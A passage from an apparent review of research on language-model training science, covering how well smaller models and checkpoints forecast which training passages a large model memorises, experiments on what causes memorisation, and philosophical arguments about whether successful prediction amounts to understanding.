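| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint, 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B checkpoint, 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
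| 12B checkpoint, 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the figures work out as follows per million passages:

| | 12B model memorises | 12B model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 1.4B model's list | 8,975 | 717 | 9,692 |
| Not on the list | 7,225 | 983,083 | 990,308 |
| Total | 16,200 | 983,800 | 1,000,000 |

The forecast is right for 99.2% of passages, but predicting "not memorised" every time would be right for 98.4%. When the small model has memorised a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. An engineer who must keep private text out of the large model's answers, though, depends on the second row. A passage missing from the list still has a 0.73% chance of being memorised, compared with 1.62% for an untested passage. If the training text contains 1,000 private passages that the large model will memorise, the engineer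 will find about 554 of them and wrongly treat the other 446 as safe.

Biderman and colleagues therefore say they would accept low precision in return for high recall, because a false alarm wastes a cheap model, while a missed passage can mean an expensive model that leaks private text. Their method offers no way to make that trade. The 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised only about 60% as many passages as the large one (9,692 against 16,200), so its recall could not have exceeded 60% even if every passage on its list had been correct. Much of the shortfall arises because the large model memorises more passages, and the small model's list does not include the additional ones.

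A graded forecast might do better. The small model could rank passages by how many of the 32 tokens it gets right, or by the probability it gives to the true continuation, and the engineer could then treat a much longer list as risky. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) provides some evidence that near misses help with forecasting. Llama 2 7B could produce 76 passages from *The Great Gatsby* nearly, but not exactly, word for word, and the 13-billion-parameter version could produce 31 of them exactly. In a comparison with the 70-billion-parameter version, 106 of 208 near misses became exact. Near misses are therefore much riskier than average passages, but about half of them did not become exact.

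### Early checkpoints of the same model

From the table, a finished smaller model appears to be a better guide than a checkpoint of the large model, even though the checkpoint is the same network at an earlier stage. The finished 1.4-billion-parameter model had higher recall than the large model's first checkpoint and took less compute. At 58% of the full compute, recall was 0.795 for the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.711 for the checkpoint. The comparison is a little uneven because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, which every checkpoint had already seen.

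An earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman and colleagues still write in their 2026 position paper that checkpoints predict final memorisation better than smaller finished models do, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the corrected figures.

The corrected study recommends the opposite for test budgets of about 10% or more of the full run's compute, because at those budgets the smallest model trained with a given amount of compute was the best predictor. If that model will not see all the text, the study advises moving the sensitive passages to the start of its training data. This advice assumed that a passage's position has no effect on whether a model memorises it, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) has since found that models are more likely to memorise text they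 see later. A test with the sensitive passages at the start could therefore underestimate the risk if they come late in the full run.

Biderman and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests on Pythia models trained on text with duplicates removed. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's recall was 0.535, and it fell to 0.497 when they required 64 matching tokens instead of 32.

Both methods are opaque predictors. They forecast one network's behaviour from another's, without using the content of the passages. Only the smaller model gives a forecast before the full run starts.

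### Predicting memorisation during fine-tuning

In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a specific task. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters each to answer multiple-choice questions, for one epoch (one pass through the data).

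A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without having memorised it, so the researchers needed a different definition of memorisation. They trained 100 extra copies of each model on random parts of the data and compared how decisively the copies answered a question when it was in their training data and when it was not. A question counted as memorised if the main model's answer was at least 55 times more likely with the question in the training data than without it.

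To make the forecast, the researchers paused training after 0.2 to 0.4 of an epoch, when the median loss had fallen by about 95%. By then the model had learned the general patterns needed to answer the easy questions. For each question, they measured how well the model's internal representation matched the correct answer. A poor match suggests that the question is an exception to the general patterns, which the model can get right only by memorising it. They proved, under simplified assumptions, that this measure averages zero for such exceptions and is positive for other questions, so they could use zero as the cut-off without fitting one to past runs.

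On average, the method caught 65.8% of the memorised questions and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. For Llama 2 on MMLU, 2.8% of questions were memorised, so a set of 10,000 such questions would contain 280 memorised ones. At the average rates, the method would catch 184 of these, miss 96, and wrongly flag 2,265 other questions. About 1.3% of the 7,551 questions it cleared would be memorised. A cleared question would therefore be about 45% as likely to be memorised as one picked at random from the full set, the same ratio as for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

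By that measure the two forecasts are equally reassuring, but Dentan and colleagues' method has two advantages. Its user can move the cut-off to catch more memorised questions in exchange for more false alarms. It also works before the model has memorised the questions, while there is still time to remove or disguise them. When Dentan and colleagues applied the checkpoint method at the same point, it did little better than chance, because it lists only the questions that the checkpoint has already memorised.

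They report that their method uses 50 times less compute than the checkpoint method. That figure does not apply to ordinary text generation, where a checkpoint can be tested for exact reproduction just by prompting it. In their setting, finding out what a checkpoint has memorised requires training 100 extra models.

Fine-tuning is an easier case because the model only has to choose one of a few answers, so a forecaster doesn't have to predict whether 32 tokens in a row will all be right. Each question also has a correct answer to compare with the model's representation, and pretraining has already made those representations useful. The loss on each question worked almost as well as the more elaborate measure. On one model and dataset, the loss ranked a memorised question above an unmemorised one 77.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the more elaborate measure.

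The same signal could mislead in pretraining, where the relation between difficulty and memorisation seems to be reversed. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) confirms that language models are far more likely to have memorised text they can easily predict. The results differ partly because defining memorisation as exact reproduction includes predictable text, which Dentan and colleagues' comparison largely excludes.

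Dentan and colleagues' forecast also requires the partly trained model's representations, so they make it during training. Their method worked unchanged on a small image classifier, where they made the forecast after 4 of 300 epochs, but they leave text generation to future work.

### Why the total can be smooth when the passages are not

Suppose that 100,000 passages are borderline for a large model, and that each independently has a 6% chance of being memorised. The model will memorise about 6,000 of them, and repeated runs would typically differ from that number by about 75. A forecaster who knows the 6% can therefore predict the total to within about 1%, but can't tell which passages will be memorised. The best guess for each passage is that it won't be, and that guess will be wrong for about 6,000 of them.

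Errors in predicting which passages a model will memorise cancel in the total because one passage can replace another without changing the count. For a similar reason, average scores on ARC Challenge can follow a regular trend even though scores on individual questions do not.

Real passages are not all equally likely to be memorised, because they differ in ways that a better forecaster could use, such as how often they occur. It is unclear how much of the remaining uncertainty is luck. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, tracked passages across Pythia models of different sizes. Of the passages that a smaller model reproduced almost perfectly, a larger model did the same for more than 90%, but scored low on a few. Chen and colleagues suggest that models memorise some passages at random. The 717 false alarms in the worked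 example fit that idea, but could also have a cause that nobody has measured.

### Attempts since 2023

Biderman and colleagues note in their position paper that the LLM360 project has replicated the 2023 study and that others have built on it. They still list as open the main question of whether one can predict, without training a large model, which specific sequences it will memorise from a dataset seen in a fixed order.

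Some later predictors require a trained model, so they cannot forecast memorisation before training. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict which tokens a model would reproduce, using the model's internal representations. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the network predicted 81% of individual tokens correctly, but it got every token right in only 6.4% of 32-token continuations. Most of the continuations it got entirely right came from passages that Pythia had not memorised.

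*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* suggests that a single rule may not work for all passages. It separates passages with many copies in the training data, passages that follow a template, and the rest. How easily the finished model predicts a passage is a good guide to memorisation only when the passage has few copies. A forecaster might therefore need the number of copies as well as a smaller model's predictions.

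The most accurate forecast comes from distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) predicts which passages the student will memorise from how well the teacher predicts them and how far a standard compression program can shrink them. Both can be measured before the student is trained. In the paper's test, the predictor flagged every passage that the student memorised, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorised.

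That result depends on having a trained teacher, which a laboratory training its largest model does not have. The test also used one memorised passage for every three unmemorised ones. At that ratio, a precision of 0.994 implies false alarms on about 0.2% of unmemorised passages. If only one passage in a thousand were memorised, the same error rate would produce about two false alarms for every correct warning. Compressibility was by far the strongest signal, so the predictor may mainly be separating repetitive text from ordinary prose. A harder test would use memorised and unmemorised passages that compress equally well, since a private letter compresses about as well as any other letter.

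Training the same large model twice, on the same text in the same order but from different starting weights, would show how much these forecasts could improve. A forecast based only on what the two runs share would be the same for both. If the second run memorised only 80% of the passages that the first did, a forecast that listed all of the first run's passages would therefore include some that the second run did not memorise.

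## Experiments on what causes memorisation

The passages that a smaller model memorises help forecast which ones a larger model will memorise, but they don't explain why either model memorises them. Researchers have looked for causes by changing a model's training data, or by comparing text it trained on at different times. One hypothesis, about the order of the training text, failed its first test but passed two later ones.

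### The first test of order

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explained in *Pythia* why they expected the order of training data to affect memorisation. Several of them pictured a language model as adding new information to its internal representations and then gradually integrating it with the rest. If so, the model has little time to integrate a passage that appears late in training, and is more likely to retain the exact words. A laboratory could then protect private text by choosing when it appears in training.

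They applied the 32-token test of exact reproduction described earlier to every training sequence, split the sequences into batches of 512 in training order, and counted the memorised ones in each batch. If the chance of memorisation is the same throughout the run, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this distribution very well, and the researchers concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

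Their check could easily have missed an effect, because it compared how often each count per batch occurred and ignored when it occurred. A steady trend would only have widened the spread of counts slightly. The 12-billion-parameter model memorised 1.62% of passages, or about 8.3 per batch, so a constant rate would give a standard deviation of 2.88. If the rate instead rose steadily from 10% below the average to 10% above it, the standard deviation would be 2.92, which is very hard to tell from 2.88 on a plot. Comparing the two halves of the run would have been far more sensitive. With 146 million sequences, the same trend would give about 1.12 million memorised passages in the first half and 1.24 million in the second.

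Exact reproduction is also a coarse measure, because seeing a passage late in training might make it noticeably more probable without the model reproducing all 32 tokens correctly. According to *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, most of the passages that Pythia models memorise have at least six copies in the training text, so the position of one copy gives little information about when the model last saw the passage.

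### Estimating the effect of seeing a passage

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used a finer measure, the logarithm of the probability a model gives a whole training sequence. This number usually rises after the model trains on the sequence, but some of the rise would have happened anyway, because the model is getting better at predicting all text. To remove that part, the paper used difference-in-differences, a method from economics.

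Suppose the average log-probability of the sequences in one batch rises from −4,800 before the model trains on them to −4,700 some time later, a gain of 100. Over the same period, the average for text that the model never trains on rises by 60, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 40. This estimate assumes that the batch's average would also have risen by 60 if the model had not trained on it, which is reasonable when sequences are assigned to batches at random.

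Lesci and colleagues applied this method to 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, using Pythia checkpoints up to step 95,000, the end of one pass through a deduplicated version of the Pile. The effect measured soon after training on a sequence was larger early in the run, when the learning rate was high. The effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the pass, many of the early batches had no statistically detectable effect left, and the last batches had the largest effect. Larger models retained more, and the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing detectable.

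This is the recency effect that the Pythia researchers had predicted. Lesci and colleagues suggest that it comes from the learning rate. When the rate is high, each update is larger and overwrites more of what the model learned before. Later updates are smaller, so the model keeps more of the text it has just seen. They did not test this by changing the learning rate schedule. In the runs they studied, the model saw late text at a low learning rate and also had less training after it, and either could produce the pattern. Training a model at a constant rate would help to separate the two explanations.

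The pattern of memorisation by position in the 410-million-parameter model correlated well with that in the 12-billion-parameter model. A small model can therefore help to forecast how position affects memorisation in a larger one on average, but not which passages the larger one will memorise.

### Traces of order in finished models

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues used the same effect to let a developer prove that somebody else's model derives from its own. The developer takes a sample of its training sequences, measures the probability that the suspect model gives to each, and checks whether sequences from later in the developer's training run tend to have higher probabilities. Because the developer shuffled its data at random, a model trained independently should show no such relation.

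The relation appeared in all five families of Pythia and OLMo models tested, usually with a correlation between 0.001 and 0.1. Chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.01 in a sample of 10,000 sequences but only about 0.001 in a sample of a million, so a correlation of 0.01 in the larger sample is not plausibly due to chance. In one comparison, a Pythia model trained on the same sequences in a different order showed almost no correlation, so the relation did not come from the text itself.

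Traces of the order of an OLMo model's first pass through its data were still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training, and in a later OLMo version after another 2.3 trillion. The method also suggested that a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had trained on the ordinary Pile rather than the deduplicated version given in its documentation.

Order affects memorisation, but it is almost useless for predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation between passages, and a correlation of 0.01 accounts for 0.01%.

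Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) present this series of studies as an example of good science, because researchers stated a prediction first and responded to a null result by improving the methods. But the later studies support the prediction more than the reasoning behind it. Nobody measured how well a model had integrated a passage into its representations, and the overwriting that Lesci and colleagues propose would also make models remember text from late in training better.

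### How many exposures it takes

Researchers can study the effect of a text's position in the training order using an existing model, because shuffling assigns position at random. The effect of the number of copies is harder to study this way, because text with thousands of copies in a web corpus, such as a software licence, also tends to be formulaic. A model might reproduce it for either reason. Inserting new text into the training data avoids this problem.

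Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained two copies of each of several Pythia checkpoints further. One copy continued on the original data, and the other saw the same data with a few sequences replaced by 256-token passages from web pages published after the Pile. The researchers also made a version of each passage with its tokens in random order. They measured the longest stretch that the model reproduced exactly, up to 64 tokens.

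To test a single exposure, the researchers put a passage in the first batch only and followed the models for 200 steps. The models reproduced the longest stretch of the passage between 25 and 100 steps later. Even then, with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens in a row from ordinary passages and about 5 from shuffled ones. Larger batches gave shorter matches, and Pythia's original batches held 1,024 sequences. The researchers had also reset the optimiser, which made memorisation easier by giving the first few batches an unusually large influence. Models of this size are therefore very unlikely to reproduce a long, arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

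The models reproduced much more text after repeated exposure. Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data once every 50,000 or every 10,000 sequences, starting from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced longer stretches after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Both models reproduced longer stretches when training started from a later checkpoint.

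That seems to conflict with Lesci and colleagues' finding that training on a sequence has a larger immediate effect early in the run, but the two measures can disagree. An early checkpoint predicts text badly, so one exposure to a passage can raise its log-probability a lot while the model still predicts most of its tokens wrongly. A later checkpoint gains less but starts closer to an exact match.

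Another result from Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. The copy of a 160-million-parameter model trained without the passages still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised stretches. In a stretch of 32 tokens, that leaves 24 for the model to learn from the passage itself. A better model that could already predict half the stretch would have only 16 to learn. This would also explain why shuffled passages were usually harder to memorise, since their tokens are almost impossible to guess.

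### Memorising after one exposure, or completing a template

If one exposure is not enough, it is puzzling that models sometimes reproduce passages that appear only once or twice in their training text. Huang and colleagues examined such cases in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Of the passages it had memorised in its original training, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million sequences, which is about 29 times over the whole run. They sorted the other 6% by hand:

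| What the rare passages turned out to be | Share |
|---|---|
| Templates whose varying details are usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Versions of other text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Number sequences or repeated text | 17% |
| Combinations of common patterns | 8% |

A passage built from a template can be rare even when the part the model has to produce is common. Suppose a file begins with a copyright notice naming an obscure programmer, followed by the standard terms of a software licence. A search for the whole passage finds one copy, because the name appears nowhere else. But the prompt already contains the name, and the terms the model has to produce may appear thousands of times. The model has memorised the licence, not that particular file. For some of the rare passages, a checkpoint saved before the passage appeared in training could already complete it.

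*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* sorts memorised text into three groups, one of which is templates, meaning only simple repeating or counting patterns. Memorisation of these patterns barely increased with model size, which suggests that even small models can continue them.

The remaining passages, which have few copies and no simple pattern, are the most likely to have been memorised after very little exposure. Their share of all memorised passages rose from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Those figures probably overstate how often models memorise after so little exposure, because the rules detect only two kinds of template. Many of the remaining passages were legal or religious texts with slight variations, or code that followed other patterns. The increase with size could therefore mean that larger models are better at retaining small differences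 between similar texts.

The experiment described earlier, in which a model completed passages that researchers had removed from its training text, supports the same point. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar result for 1,000 sequences in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. A forecast based on the number of copies would therefore have to count near copies too.

### Repetition over a full training run

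Huang and colleagues used short stretches of extra training, whereas Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models from scratch with and without chosen text. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The chosen text included book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer items at the higher numbers, so formulaic items were no more likely than others to get many copies. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the chosen text, to keep the number of copies accurate.

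The inserted text totalled 79.9 million tokens (0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger) and did not reduce the models' general performance. The main result is that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. The same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, which Wei and colleagues call dilution. The table shows the average distance between copies.

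| Copies | Tokens per copy, 100-billion-token corpus | Tokens per copy, 500-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 billion | 125 billion |
| 16 | 6.3 billion | 31 billion |
| 64 | 1.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 256 | 0.4 billion | 2 billion |

If memorisation depended only on relative frequency, a model would memorise text with 64 copies in the larger corpus slightly less well than text with 16 copies in the smaller one. Even 256 copies in the smaller corpus is a lower rate than in the insertion experiments on Pythia, where one exposure per 50,000 sequences meant one per 100 million tokens.

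Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models that saw the chosen text only during certain phases of training. The models could forget text that appeared early and did not appear again. This result agrees with the recency effect and tests it by directly controlling when the text appears. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early and using a larger corpus. Early placement gives less protection if similar text keeps appearing later.

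One possible cause of dilution is forgetting between exposures. Suppose each copy raises a passage's log-probability by one unit, and that gain halves every 10 billion tokens. Just after the last of 16 evenly spaced copies, the total gain would be about 2.8 units in the smaller corpus and 1.1 in the larger, where the copies are further apart. The other possible cause is that a larger corpus contains more text to fit in the model's limited storage.

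An experiment could test whether forgetting or competition for storage explains dilution by putting all 16 copies in the last 100 billion tokens of the longer run, with the same spacing as in the shorter run and the same learning rates over those tokens. If forgetting explains it, the model should memorise the text about as well as in the shorter run, or slightly better because it is already more capable when it reaches the copies. If competition for storage explains it, the model should memorise the text less well than in the shorter run.

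### How much a network can store

Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. A token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits to specify, so a string of 64 tokens takes 704. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half still lacks 1 bit per token, or 64 bits in total, so it has stored 640 of the 704 bits.

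As the researchers added more strings, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. This maximum was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters could therefore store about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes.

That is small compared with a training corpus. Ordinary text takes about 2.9 bits per token to encode, even with a good language model whose loss is 2.0 nats per token. A capacity of 450 megabytes would hold about 1.2 billion such tokens, or 0.4% of a 300-billion-token corpus. The real share must be lower, because the model also has to store general knowledge of language.

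Morris and colleagues used capacity to predict how well someone could tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The usual test, called membership inference, classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low. They trained models on different amounts of real text and fitted a curve relating the test's score, which is 0.5 for random guessing, to the ratio of capacity to dataset size. They then used the curve to choose dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for larger models, with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

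They report that the measured scores were generally within about 1.5 percentage points of the predictions. The errors were largest at 0.75, where the curve is steepest and a small error in the ratio changes the prediction most. The curve also implies that the test should barely work on models trained on far more text than they can store. This fits a finding by Duan and colleagues, cited by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, that such tests hardly beat guessing on Pythia models. The tests may do poorly there partly because training text and other text often overlap.

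This account is partly mechanistic because it is based on a cause, limited storage, that is measured on random strings rather than inferred from results on real text. But the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is fitted to measurements, and nobody has derived it from the structure of the network. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter from 16 to 32 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so numerical precision alone doesn't determine the figure. The curve that converts capacity into a test score also has constants fitted to past runs. A new architecture or optimiser might need new values for both the capacity figure and these constants.

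### Combining the causes

A laboratory can set most of these causes before a run. It chooses the model size, the amount and order of the text, and the learning-rate schedule, and it can count or remove copies. Finding near copies takes more work but does not require training the model. The laboratory cannot set in advance how capable the model will be when it reaches a given passage, which affects how readily the model memorises the words and depends on everything it has learned by then.

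The evidence on that last point is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorise more readily. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb text best about 10% to 20% of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity earlier. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also finds that much of the memorisation in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model happens early. Biderman, Khan and colleagues suggest that how readily a model memorises text depends on its spare capacity, its linguistic competence and the other text competing for that capacity. They list combining these factors into a theory as an open problem.

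Such a theory would need a common measure. The existing studies report changes in log-probability (Lesci et al.), the length of an exact match (Huang et al.), a correlation between ranks (Kuditipudi et al.) and a number of bits (Morris et al.). There is no established way to convert between these measures, so nobody can yet calculate whether 4 late copies of a passage have as much effect as 16 early ones.

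Researchers could start with the Hubble models. Wei and colleagues varied the number of copies at both model sizes, but the timing only at 1 billion parameters. Researchers could use the smaller models to fit a formula for the combined effect of copies and timing, then use measured capacity to adjust it for 8 billion parameters. Before training a new 8-billion-parameter model with the chosen text appearing only in the first quarter of its run, they would register a prediction of how much of the text with 16 copies it would reproduce. A wrong prediction would suggest that capacity alone does not explain the effect of model size. The larger model might also predict more of the words without memorising them, or forget them more slowly.

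## What successful prediction shows about understanding

Marin forecast the final loss of its large Delphi run to within 0.2%, using a curve that does not explain why loss falls. Biderman and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that a success like this is a sign of understanding but does not amount to it.

### Predict, intervene, design

They describe three abilities that a science of training should provide. Prediction means forecasting a property from the training setup before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervention means noticing during a run that the network is on course to develop undesirable properties and steering it away from them. Design means choosing the desired properties first, then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. They consider each ability harder than the one before because it requires everything the earlier one did and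 more.

Researchers can't score a theory the way they score a model on a benchmark, so Biderman and colleagues measure progress by the ability to predict a network's properties and to guide interventions. They call these abilities necessary because a theory that offers neither is hardly a theory. They are not sufficient, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve, or design a procedure by searching through enough configurations, without knowing why either worked.

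Choosing a learning rate by searching NCPL's forecasts is a small example of design by search. The Wright brothers used the same approach on a larger scale when they designed their aircraft from tables of lift and drag they had measured in a wind tunnel, well before aerodynamic theory could explain the measurements.

### Explanation as prediction after the fact

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions that held beforehand. The same deduction is a prediction if it is made before the event.

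This would let many fitted curves count as explanations. Anyone can deduce an excess loss of 0.20 from the invented power law used earlier and the fact that a laboratory trained a model on 256 billion tokens. If the formula is a law, the deduction explains the loss.

Critics answered with cases where the deduction works but doesn't explain the result. A falling barometer reliably predicts a storm but does not explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain. In another case, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Either length can be deduced from the other, but only the pole's height explains the shadow's length. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but using a lamp to move the shadow does not change the pole.

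The passages a smaller Pythia model has memorised help predict which ones a larger model will memorise because both models trained on the same text. Making the small model forget a passage would not affect the large one, just as changing a barometer's reading would not affect the weather. Inferring from a scaling exponent of 0.35 that a data surface has 11 dimensions is like calculating a pole's height from its shadow. The result may be correct, but the exponent does not explain why the surface has 11 dimensions, and the shadow does not explain the pole's height.

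In each case, the deduction does not cover what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence of understanding than a successful forecast. It is still incomplete, because a person can know that a switch turns on a light without knowing anything about electricity.

### What a forecast guards against

Scientists nevertheless give a theory more credit for predicting a result than for being built to fit it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober examined why in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They imagined one scientist who builds a theory to fit all the data, and another who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest.

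They argue that fitting a curve before the new data arrive does not in itself make the curve more credible. A successful prediction helps because it is evidence against overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a particular set of measurements. A polynomial with ten constants can pass exactly through ten measured losses and be far off on the eleventh. An outsider who cannot see how somebody built a curve can take a successful prediction as a sign that it follows the trend. If the builder can show that they limited the number of constants, a good fit to known data may be equally persuasive.

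Marin's registered forecasts were a held-out test, and they gave evidence that its curve was not overfitted. Such a test can rule out overfitting without identifying what causes the outcome. For example, a curve that predicts storms from barometer readings can pass a held-out test even though barometer readings don't cause storms.

### Whether a true explanation must predict well

The claim that prediction is necessary also needs care, because a true explanation can forecast worse than a false one. The statistician Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that explanation and prediction call for different choices at every stage of a study, from collecting data to judging the model. A researcher who wants an explanation tries to represent the causes correctly, while a forecaster tries to minimize total error, part of which comes from estimating the model's constants.

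Suppose a setting raises the loss by 0.01, and a researcher estimates this effect from a few noisy runs with a typical error of 0.03. Using the estimate adds an average squared error of 0.03² = 0.0009 to the forecasts, while ignoring the setting adds only 0.01² = 0.0001. The formula that omits a real cause therefore forecasts better until the researcher has enough runs to bring the typical error below 0.01.

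The exponent that the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts for WikiText is very uncertain. So even if the theory is right, a laboratory that only wants to predict the loss of its next run on WikiText would probably do better to fit a curve.

When chance affects an outcome, we may also be able to explain it without being able to predict it. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, yet most people with untreated syphilis never do. Syphilis helps explain a case of paresis, but a doctor who predicted paresis for every patient with untreated syphilis would usually be wrong. Hempel replied that such an incomplete explanation was inadequate. Similarly, having three layers helped make success possible, but not likely, for the networks that Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained to add long numbers.

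A theory of training still has to predict something that could turn out false, such as a probability or the direction in which a change will move the result, but it doesn't have to give the best available forecast of every number. This weaker requirement is enough for Biderman and colleagues' argument, because they object to theories that predict nothing at all.

### A network that predicted orbits

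The history of astronomy suggests a way to test how far prediction alone can go. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could forecast the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits would take the same step from prediction to explanation.

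A transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. It could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

In Newton's theory, a planet's next position follows from the state of the solar system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial datasets in which the right answer was always a simple function of that state, then examined its answers for new orbits. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states. It also often gave different answers for orbits with similar states, which a network that worked from the state would treat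 alike.

They also tested it on force directly. They fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best describes a set of numbers, to its answers. Newton's law is

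force ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true state, the search found Newton's law in every sample.

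The comparison favours the model that received the state, because the state includes the masses. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the orbit network had little chance of inferring the mass from positions. But the missing masses cannot explain the whole result. The force on any one planet weakens with the square of its distance from the sun, whatever its mass, and none of the five formulas has that form.

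Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original experiment represented positions. That experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with random starting vectors, so the network had to learn from data which positions were next to each other. The researchers trained new networks on simpler orbits with one planet, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to the inputs so the networks would learn to handle small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions the networks could use.

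| Earlier positions available | How well its internal values gave the force (R²) | How well they gave the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 1 would mean that a weighted sum of the network's internal values gives the quantity exactly. The network with two positions came closer to Newton, but the network with 100, which came closer to Kepler, predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects an ellipse less when it is fitted through many points. Shmueli's point that a model closer to the underlying law can predict less accurately also applies here.

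The measurements show which quantities the networks' internal values contain, but not whether the networks use them. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would predict better in situations far outside its training data, but they did not test this. One test would be to give the planet a push halfway through its orbit. The push would not change the force at each point, so a network that works from the last two positions should be accurate again once both come from after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would mix positions from the old and new orbits for much longer.

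### Readable formulas and unreadable networks

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can gain understanding from a model whose inner workings they cannot follow, provided that enough evidence links the model to the thing it represents. A lack of that evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, limits understanding. On her account, the trouble in the orbit experiment would not be that the network is unreadable.

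Her examples include a network that classifies skin lesions from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to what they understand. She contrasts it with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers connected its accuracy to a theory about hormones before birth, but the evidence for that connection was weak, and the network might have been using grooming or the style of the photograph.

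Her argument applies equally to a readable formula and an unreadable network when either is used to predict training results. Anyone can follow the arithmetic of the Chinchilla formula, but it doesn't explain why loss falls with more data. New training runs could supply the missing evidence for NCPL's forecast about weight decay, whether or not anyone could interpret NCPL's weights. On this view, Biderman and colleagues are right to object to predictors that explain nothing, but making the predictors easier to read would not by itself answer the objection.

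### Objections from engineering, automation and history

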